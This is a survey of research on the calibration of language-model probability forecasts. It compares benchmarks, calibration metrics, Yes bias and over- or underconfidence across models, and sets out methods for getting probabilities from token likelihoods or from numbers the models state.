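*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) provides more direct evidence that market prices improve calibration. It covers markets on whether company executives will mention certain words in earnings calls. Models made better-calibrated forecasts when asked to treat the market's probability as a baseline and evaluate it, especially for mid-range probabilities.

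The names Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B appear on both benchmarks, although Nel describes both models as reasoning versions and Yang and colleagues do not. Kimi-K2 had an ECE of 0.048 with news and prices, and a 12-point gap between confidence and accuracy without them. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 0.118 and 16 points. Both models had smaller errors with news and prices, which fits the explanation, but the questions and model versions differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the change is due to prices.

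### Measurements of newer models

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested later models and kept market prices out of the prompt. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no news or other context. On the half that resolved after June 2025, always giving the base rate would score 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Two older open-weight models did less well. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate.

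Newer versions of Claude were no better. Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, by 0.009. Li, Li and Cong describe the later questions as beyond every Claude model's training data, but they list cutoffs of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so some outcomes may have leaked into the training data. Leakage would mostly have helped the newer models, which strengthens the evidence that they did not improve.

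The paper splits the Brier score of Opus, apparently version 4.6, into a calibration error of 0.012 and discrimination of 0.034. The discrimination is the same as for Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench. Subtracting the part expected from chance also brings the calibration errors close together, to about 0.013 on KalshiBench and 0.011 in this paper. So when Claude has no access to news, its results on two quite different sets of questions are nearly the same. It is moderately miscalibrated, and it loses more from weak discrimination than from miscalibration.

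The newest models with published calibration figures appear in FABench, a backtest that Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Models answer 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. They can search a news archive and a filtered version of the web that excludes prediction-market sites.

With full search, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110 and Qwen3.6-35B had 0.139. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.06 on this many questions, so GPT-6 Astra's result is consistent with good calibration. Such a forecaster would rarely get an ECE as high as 0.110 by chance. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall Brier scores, about 0.173 and 0.181 when converted from the Brier Index, compared with 0.236 for a base-rate forecaster.

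Searching lowered the ECE of all eight models except Qwen3.6-35B. GPT-6 Astra's result therefore suggests that a model can be well calibrated using news alone, without a market price to copy. However, AI agents wrote most of FABench's questions, some with the outcomes visible, and 62% of the questions resolved Yes. A model biased toward Yes could look better calibrated on such a set than on questions where most events don't happen.

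### Slope and intercept

Two numbers can describe the direction of the errors, which ECE leaves out. They use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A simple description of a calibration curve is then the line

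logit(observed rate) = *a* + *b* × logit(stated probability).

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1, and each kind of error changes one of the two.

| *a* | *b* | Stated | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 90% | 79% | Overconfidence |
| 0 | 1.5 | 70% | 78% | Underconfidence |
| −0.7 | 1 | 50% | 33% | Yes bias |

The slope is an exponent on the odds. In the first row, a slope of 0.6 turns odds of 9 into 9 to the power 0.6, which is 3.7, or 79%. The intercept *a* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *a*. An intercept of −0.7 halves the odds, so a stated 50% goes from odds of 1 to one half, or 33%.

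A forecaster can make both kinds of error at once. Fitting the line to Claude Opus 4.5's ten bins on KalshiBench gives *a* = −0.28 and *b* = 0.48, with standard errors of about 0.12 and 0.09. By this line, events that Claude put at 90% happened 68% of the time, those at 50% happened 43%, and those at 10% happened 21%. The slope indicates strong overconfidence, and the intercept indicates a modest Yes bias. Part of the intercept may be an artifact. On at least 14 questions, Claude answered "no" but gave a number of 50 or more, which may have been its confidence in No rather than its probability of Yes.

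Claude's average confidence was only 4.5 points above its accuracy, even though its extreme forecasts were so poor, because many of its forecasts were between 30% and 70%. In that range, the fitted line's low slope moves the observed rate only slightly away from the forecast. The average over all the questions therefore hides most of the error in the extreme forecasts.

### One pattern, two diagnoses

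Suppose that events a model puts at 29% happen 12% of the time. On a plot of the probability of Yes, this point lies below the diagonal, which many papers call overconfidence. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which plots calibration curves for models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, applies this label to every point below the diagonal. But a 29% chance of Yes is a 71% chance of No, and No is right 88% of the time, so the same forecasts look underconfident on a plot of confidence in the more likely answer.

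This one point also fits two lines. A pure Yes bias with *a* = −1.1 and *b* = 1 turns 29% into 12%, and so does pure underconfidence with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.2. To tell them apart, researchers need forecasts above 50%. Events forecast at 71% would happen 45% of the time with the Yes bias and 88% of the time with underconfidence.

The mix of questions can therefore change whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident, even when its behavior stays the same. If a model has the Yes bias in the table above (*a* = −0.7), events it gives a 20% chance happen 11% of the time, so No, which it gives an 80% chance, is correct 89% of the time. Events it gives an 80% chance happen 67% of the time. So the model looks underconfident on a set of long shots, such as which of thirty teams will win a title, and overconfident on a set where most of its forecasts are above 50%.

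In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures that it had chosen itself. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%. The paper calls all five bins of estimates overconfident, in the everyday sense that the model overrated its own ability. In statistical terms, the model has a very large Yes bias, because it succeeded less often than it predicted in every bin. The estimates still separated the conjectures to some extent, as one that the model resolved had a higher estimate than one it did not about 71% of the time. The model was predicting its own success, so the error may not be the same size for forecasts of elections or economic data.

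A Yes bias can also be mislabeled as optimism. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. They added the two answers, subtracted 100, and called a positive score optimistic. But an optimistic model that gave 80% to success and 20% to failure would score zero, however unlikely success really was. The paper's opening example of a distorted forecast, 70% for a startup's success and 15% for its failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimistic.

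The score measures Yes bias without requiring any outcomes to be known. Exactly one of the two events must happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%. GPT-5.4's answers added up to 110% on average, so they were on average five points too high, whatever the true probabilities were. GLM-4.7-flash's answers were about eight points too high and Gemini Pro 3.1's about two. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias, with answers about three and four points too low, respectively. The scenarios were short, invented ones about exams, projects and businesses, so the size of the bias may be different for real events.

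### Which way do models err?

Language models are probably overconfident when they make single forecasts without news or market prices. All five models on KalshiBench were more confident than accurate, even after correcting for the confusion about the prompt. Claude's slope of 0.48 is several standard errors below 1. But the 300 questions cover less than seven weeks, and many are about the same sports and political events, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty.

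It is less settled whether models have a general bias toward Yes. OptimismBench found this bias in 14 of 16 models and the opposite bias in the other two. Yang and colleagues tested for it on their subset of 100 events by also asking for the probability of No. They subtracted that answer from 100% and averaged the result with the original forecast. If a model overstates both Yes and No by the same amount, the two errors cancel. This lowered ECE for four of the five models, for example from 0.046 to 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 4, which they take as evidence that models lean toward Yes. However, most of the improvements were small, and GPT-5 got slightly worse. ECE also varied considerably between the subset and the full set, so the result is suggestive at best.

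Other researchers say models hedge by giving probabilities too close to 50%, and *AIA Forecaster* makes this claim about its own models. Yang and colleagues also describe models as more conservative than the market, because the models mostly gave lower probabilities than the market did to outcomes that happened. But this comparison uses only markets that resolved Yes, so it can't show underconfidence.

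Suppose a market gives perfectly calibrated forecasts for 100 events, 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest. A model with less information gives 70% to a different half and 30% to the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated. Among the 50 events that happen, the market's average forecast is 82% and the model's is 58%. The model's average is lower because it has less information, and making its forecasts more extreme would make them miscalibrated. Rarely forecasting 95% is a calibration error only if the events that a model puts at, say, 80% happen more than 80% of the time.

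The 2026 football World Cup seems to be a real case of this. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, collected forecasts of all 104 matches from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, each with web search. All four were underconfident in the result they considered most likely, with ECEs from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. Their accuracy was 65–68%, about the same as on KalshiBench, so easier questions do not explain why the models were underconfident here instead of overconfident.

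The bookmakers' odds explain much of this underconfidence. Favorites that the odds gave about a 48% chance won 62% of the time, and those given about 62% won 78% of the time. Ding and colleagues point out that the tournament had fewer upsets than the odds implied. The four models' forecasts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four chose the same result in 92% of matches, so they are closer to one observation of underconfidence than four. The sample is also so small that, with forecasts spread over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08.

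In other settings, difficulty can still affect whether models are overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks in which an answer counted as correct if it fell within a certain distance of the truth. With a margin of 20 years, the models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. As the margin shrank, they went from underconfident to overconfident. This suggests that the same model could appear underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, although these tasks were not forecasts.

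Averaging several forecasts is another possible source of disagreement, since an average is usually less extreme than the individual forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the predictions of seven model versions for football matches and found curves that broadly followed the diagonal, with no consistent bias. That could mean that each model was well calibrated, or that averaging moderated overconfident forecasts. Averaging over different wordings of the prompt has less effect. When Yang and colleagues averaged the forecasts from four wordings for each of five models, the ECE changed by 0.011 for Llama 4 Scout and by no more than 0.004 for the others, because each model gave similar answers to all four.

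It is harder to tell whether newer models err differently from older ones. Overall scores did not improve between versions of Claude in the Polymarket study. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE of 0.110 on FABench is close to Opus 4.5's 0.120 on KalshiBench, although the newer model could search for news. OpenAI's models went from a 15-point gap for GPT-5.2 to an ECE of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5.2 had no news to read. No one has published results for both models on the same questions, so an improvement in the model can't be separated from the benefit of search.

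## On which kinds of question is calibration worst or untested?

A model can be well calibrated across a whole benchmark but badly calibrated on one type of question in it. The clearest measured weakness is in numeric ranges. Ranges that models give as 90% likely to contain the true number contain it only about 60–80% of the time. Differences between topics are much less certain, because few studies have enough questions on each topic. There is almost no evidence about very unlikely events, horizons of several years or conditional forecasts.

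### Topics and added news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared topics directly. They collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, dated January to July 2025, and filtered out trivial ones such as "Daily coinflip". They drew 150 questions from the 392 that remained, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. They did this once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. In the table, arrows point from the results without news to the results with news.

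| Category | Accuracy, mean of four models | GPT-5 Brier | GPT-5 ECE | Claude 3.7 Brier | Claude 3.7 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.36 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
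| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.30 |

The other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, had higher ECEs without news, 0.20–0.36 and 0.26–0.49, but these figures are unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly and still had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. The likely cause is that confidence in "no" was confused with the probability of Yes, as in Nel's study. Karkar and Chopra's examples include one "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. GPT-5's and Claude's figures look more plausible, but they may contain some of the same error.

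Even if those figures are right, 25 questions are too few to compare calibration between topics. With 25 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an ECE of about 0.2. GPT-5 averaged 0.19 across the six categories without news and 0.20 with it. Its low ECE on geopolitics is also weak evidence of good calibration, because chance errors are smaller when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used only 5%, 15%, 85% and 95% would average about 0.09, the same as GPT-5's ECE on geopolitics.

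The difference in accuracy between geopolitics and finance is more convincing, at about three standard errors, but it may only mean that more of the geopolitics questions had an obvious answer.

News raised average accuracy in finance and sports and lowered it in entertainment and technology. Karkar and Chopra describe three ways it misled the models:

- **Recency bias:** A model gave the S&P 500 a 34% chance of closing above 6,050 on a certain day. After reading about record highs, it said 54%, and the index stayed below.
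- **Rumors:** A model was 85% sure that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. Headlines about a likely increase moved it to "yes" with 65% confidence, and it was wrong.
- **Changed definitions:** Asked whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March, a model correctly said yes. With news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and said no.

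These examples show how news can mislead a model, but not how often it does, and a single outcome can't show that 54% was a bad forecast. On FABench, where models chose their own searches, searching usually lowered ECE. Ten snippets that match the wording of a question may be a poor substitute for proper research.

On Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025, Li, Li and Cong found that the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.123–0.166 for weather and 0.195–0.208 for sports. They conclude that topic matters far more than the version of Claude, but a Brier score also depends on the base rate. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) explains that daily temperature markets offer mutually exclusive outcomes, so most of those outcomes must resolve No. If 15% of the weather questions resolved Yes, someone who always forecast 15% would score 0.128,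 about as well as Claude. Scores in small categories are also unstable. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Opus 4.1 had its best category score (0.102) and Opus 4.6 had its worst (0.229).

Research on human forecasts has far more data than research on language-model forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, but had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas. Prophet Arena, the largest language-model benchmark described so far, covers only 1,367 events, most of them in sports.

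### Dates and numeric ranges

Many practical questions ask for a date or a quantity. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a benchmark of 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions that includes both kinds as well as yes-or-no questions. They tested small, older models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 7B, and estimated the models' confidence from token probabilities.

FORECAST compares a model's confidence with the Metaculus crowd's instead of with outcomes, so it does not measure calibration in the usual sense. For yes-or-no questions, the target confidence is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = log₂(2*P*) and *P* is the probability the crowd gave to the correct answer just before the question resolved. If the crowd was certain and right, *P* is 1 and the target is only 0.73, so a model that was certain and right loses points. By the formula as written, a model that gave the wrong answer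 with 73% confidence on the same question would get a perfect score.

The published scores don't seem to follow this formula either. OLMo-7B scored 0.82. The squared error can't exceed 0.53 when the crowd favors the correct outcome, so a score that high would require the crowd to have favored the wrong outcome on more than 60% of the questions just before they resolved.

The results for dates and quantities are weak evidence about calibration. Each model answered between 6 and 26 date questions, and nearly all had an error close to the maximum of 1. On quantities, the score meant to assess confidence was almost the same as the error of the model's best guess (0.72 and 0.75 for GPT-2 XL, for example), so confidence hardly affected the score.

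Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) provide much better evidence in *QuantSightBench*. They asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numeric questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles published from January to August 2025. If a model were calibrated, 90% of its ranges would contain the answer.

| Model | Share of 90% ranges containing the answer |
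|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain these gaps. The result is also easier to interpret than most yes-or-no results, because a range has no Yes side and a bias toward Yes therefore can't be mistaken for overconfidence. The ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, and the models' stated confidence in them was too high.

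A forecaster could cover 90% of the answers by giving enormous ranges on nine questions out of ten and tiny ones on the tenth. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use an interval score, for which lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance to the answer if the answer falls outside. Raising the upper end by one unit adds one point to the score, but subtracts 20 if the answer still lies above the range. This improves the expected score only if the chance of an answer above the range is more than 5%. The same applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Qin and Andriushchenko compute the score on logarithms, so that questions about millions don't outweigh questions about percentages. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a better interval score.

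Several conditions affected how often the ranges contained the answer:

- **Size:** For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most were below 65%.
- **Requested confidence:** Three models gave wider ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's share fell from 75% to 68%.
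- **Reasoning:** More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's share from 65% to 73%, but made little difference for GPT-5.1.
- **Searching:** When models searched once, about 86% of the ranges contained the answer, compared with 65% when they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions, which prompt more searches.

Some of the questions hardly required forecasting. One asked how many people had died in the Air India crash of June 2025, and another asked for a climate finance target that countries had agreed in November 2024. Such questions make the models look better calibrated than they are on uncertain quantities. Unit errors would make them look worse, since a model that answers in millions instead of single units misses by a factor of a million. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, mentions a bot that lost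 80 points on one question because of a units bug. Unit errors might explain part of the poor coverage of very large numbers.

Numeric questions are still uncommon in live tests. FutureEval includes them, but ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026. These ask for points on a numeric distribution.

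### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Whether a disaster has a 1% or a 3% chance of happening matters a great deal, but confusing the two adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Published calibration curves rarely show how often events forecast at below 5% happen. Most use ten bins, and the lowest bin combines forecasts of 1% with forecasts of 9%. Yang and colleagues found that o3 was almost always right in this bin, which could mean it was right 99% of the time or 97% of the time.

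If the line fitted earlier to Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on KalshiBench held for probabilities as low as 1%, events that Claude put at 1% would happen about 8% of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from ten wide bins, not a measured frequency.

To measure the frequency directly, suppose a model gives many events a 1% chance, and a tester wants to know whether the true rate is *p*₀ = 1% or *p*₁ = 3%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. In the normal approximation, these requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of forecasts needed is

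*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² = [(0.164 + 0.144) / 0.02]² ≈ 240.

An exact calculation gives about 260 forecasts. With that many, a tester can flag a problem if six or more of the events happen. The chance of six or more is 5% if the true rate is 1%, and 80% if it is 3%.

All 240 forecasts have to be near 1%, so if a model gives that probability to one question in twenty, the benchmark needs 4,800 questions. KalshiBench has 300 and FABench has 287. If the questions are as closely related as in the earlier example of 30 groups of ten, the number of forecasts needed at 1% rises from 240 to about 670. Even if none of 100 events forecast at 1% happens, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

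*Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives a real example with market prices instead of model forecasts. Of 178 resolved Polymarket markets, 160 had prices of 55% or less. The prices implied that 60 of these would resolve Yes, and 50 did. This fits the favorite–longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes, but according to the paper, 178 markets are too few to establish it. The 160 markets also included events priced as high as 55%, not only the rarest ones.

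Wrongly recorded outcomes are another obstacle, since a 2% error rate makes a true rate of 1% look like 3%. Misread questions have a similar effect. The Metaculus review reports that bots sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a nearly certain forecast. If a model does this on 2% of the questions where it says 1%, and those events then happen, the events it rates at 1% will happen about 3% of the time, even if its other forecasts are perfect.

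People already use language models to forecast very rare events. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, introduced a dashboard where several models estimate the risk of catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, and cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. A tester would need about 800 comparable questions to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.9%. Good calibration on elections and sports can't substitute for testing on such questions. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that, for numeric forecasts, even a forecaster who is calibrated overall can be unreliable in the extremes.

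### Horizons of several years

Most of the outcomes in these benchmarks became known within weeks or months of the forecast. The closest evidence on longer periods comes from tests of models with outdated knowledge, which is a slightly different problem. The Metaculus review cites a backtest in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Calibration does not necessarily worsen when accuracy falls. Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.023 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.012 on those that resolved after June 2025, although its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034. They did not separate questions that resolved weeks after the training cutoff from those that resolved many months later.

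Results from statistical models give some reason for concern about long-term forecasts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that extend series of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. Their worst calibration error at any step of a forecast more than doubled between short-term and long-term tasks. However, these are not language models, and "short-term" and "long-term" refer to steps in a series, not to years of political or technological change.

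A good record on short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones, partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster believes it is 1%. The monthly error is two percentage points, which takes hundreds of forecasts to detect. Over five years, the forecaster would give the event a 45% chance of happening at least once, when the true figure is 84%.

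Forecasting habits that work on short-term questions can also fail on long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of assuming things will change more slowly than expected, which is usually sensible over weeks but may be wrong over a decade. It adds that forecasters can't learn quickly from long-term questions, because the answers take years to arrive. The standard FutureEval prompt similarly tells models to favor the status quo.

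Forecasters with a good record in one area can do badly in another, such as AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, which it did. Events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen, so this one is weak evidence of poor calibration, but Alexander describes underestimates every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, despite their strong record on geopolitics. These errors share a cause, so they are more like one large error than many independent ones.

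*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions from 2021 about AI up to 2026. The technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Several forecasting companies already sell AI-generated conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such forecasts in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. This was apparently because the models did not fully understand the task. Experts told Alexander that models had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expected better measurements within a few months.

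Conditional forecasts are slow to test because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If that happens one time in five, getting 240 scorable forecasts takes 1,200 questions. According to the institute's page on the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), its risk dashboard also includes questions about how the chance of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The world will follow only one of those paths, so forecasts for the others can't be scored.

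Testers can check immediately whether a model's answers fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this with sets of related questions. For example, a model can be asked whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, whether it will if the Democrats win the House of Representatives, and whether it will if they don't. Suppose the model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning, and gives revenue a 30% chance of exceeding $1 trillion if they win and a 10% chance if they don't. Its overall forecast should then be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. If its overall forecast is 35% instead, at least one of its answers is wrong. But answers that fit together can still all be badly calibrated.

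Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Alexander points out that a bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad before the election. If it is bad, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad afterwards. If it is good, these chances are 40% and 20%. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy after the election is then 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, even though the winner has no effect on the economy in this example.

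One suggestion is to ask a model for forecasts under many combinations of conditions, so that it compares outcomes that differ only in who wins. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but he knows of no studies on how well it works. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. The repeated games show the true effect of the change, although success in a game may not carry over to real policies.

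Randomized trials can test forecasts of an action's effects in the real world, because random assignment lets researchers estimate what the action caused. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's predictions with the result of a trial on how much language models help novices with laboratory work. Researchers could ask models for the same kind of prediction, but they would need many trials to plot a calibration curve.

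Without a trial, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if a policy had not changed. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asks language models and 12 people to predict whether policy changes led to an "increase", a "decrease" or no change ("stable") in activity on a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. The correct answers come from comparing actual activity with the level expected without each change, as estimated by a statistical model fitted to earlier data. Any error in that model therefore carries over into the answers. The 40 questions are also far from independent, because they cover only five policy changes.

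Models have also been overconfident when estimating causal effects from data. *CausalDS* (2026) gave models data and asked for 95% ranges for the size of an effect. Every model's ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's only 46% of the time.

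## Are a model's token probabilities better calibrated than the numbers it states?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A forecast can therefore come from a number the model writes, such as "70%", or from the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes". On factual questions, studies disagree about which is better calibrated, partly because they measure token probabilities in different ways. Few studies compare the two on real events. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, and found that stated numbers were much better calibrated than the probabilities of Yes-or-No tokens when the models reasoned before answering.

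### Five ways to obtain a probability

The simplest token method is to tell the model to answer Yes or No and read the probabilities of those two tokens. Software usually reports them as natural logarithms. If "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.4 and "No" has −1.6, the probabilities are *e*^(−0.4) = 0.67 and *e*^(−1.6) = 0.20. The other 0.13 belongs to tokens such as "Probably", so testers usually divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two, which gives 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20) = 77%. The result measures how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

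Another method shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this confidence as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). The method needs the same access, but it suits open-ended questions better because a model might split its probability between wordings such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". The probability of either wording is then not the probability that the answer is right. For a yes-or-no forecast, the two methods are almost the same.

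A tester can also ask for a probability directly, which works with any model. The number a model states may not match its token probabilities, however, and stated numbers tend to cluster on a few values.

A fourth method combines the last approach with token probabilities. Instead of taking the one number the model happens to write, the tester averages over all the numbers it could have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with the first digit after "0.":

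*c* = Σ P(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05), for *d* from 0 to 9.

The 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so a 7 counts as 0.75. If the model gives 50% to the digit 7, 30% to 6 and 20% to 8, the average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.74. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses a similar average over two digits. This method performed about as well as repeatedly asking for a number with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets.

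Finally, the tester can ask the same question many times and either average the stated numbers or count the Yes answers. This needs no special access but costs more. Counting measures how consistent the model's answers are, and it is imprecise with few samples. If seven of ten answers are Yes, the estimate is 70% with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points.

### Why reasoning makes a Yes or No token extreme

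Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on what they have written. The formulas in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) make this dependence explicit. If *r* stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the model's overall probability of answering Yes is

P(Yes | question) = Σ P(*r* | question) × P(Yes | question, *r*),

where the sum covers everything the model might have written. Reading the token after a single piece of reasoning gives only the last factor.

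Suppose 70% of the arguments a model might write conclude that an event will happen and 30% conclude that it won't. After each argument, the model gives 99% probability to the answer it has just argued for. A tester who reads the probability of "yes" after one argument will see either 99% or 1%. To get an estimate near 70%, the tester has to sample many arguments and average the probabilities.

A stated number also follows from the reasoning, but that reasoning can itself conclude with a probability. If it ends with "about 70%", the model will write 70%, so averaging over the number tokens may change very little.

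### Early experiments on factual questions

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the True-or-False method. They also trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answers were correct. They worked mainly with base models and found that large ones had very well calibrated token probabilities after a simple rescaling.

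In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence. They set the target confidence for each question to the model's accuracy on that type of question. A model can match these targets by learning how often it answers each type correctly, even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a type.

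In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked preference-tuned models to state probabilities, without extra training. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged here over the three sets.

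| Model | Share of ten sampled answers | One guess with a stated number | Four guesses with stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
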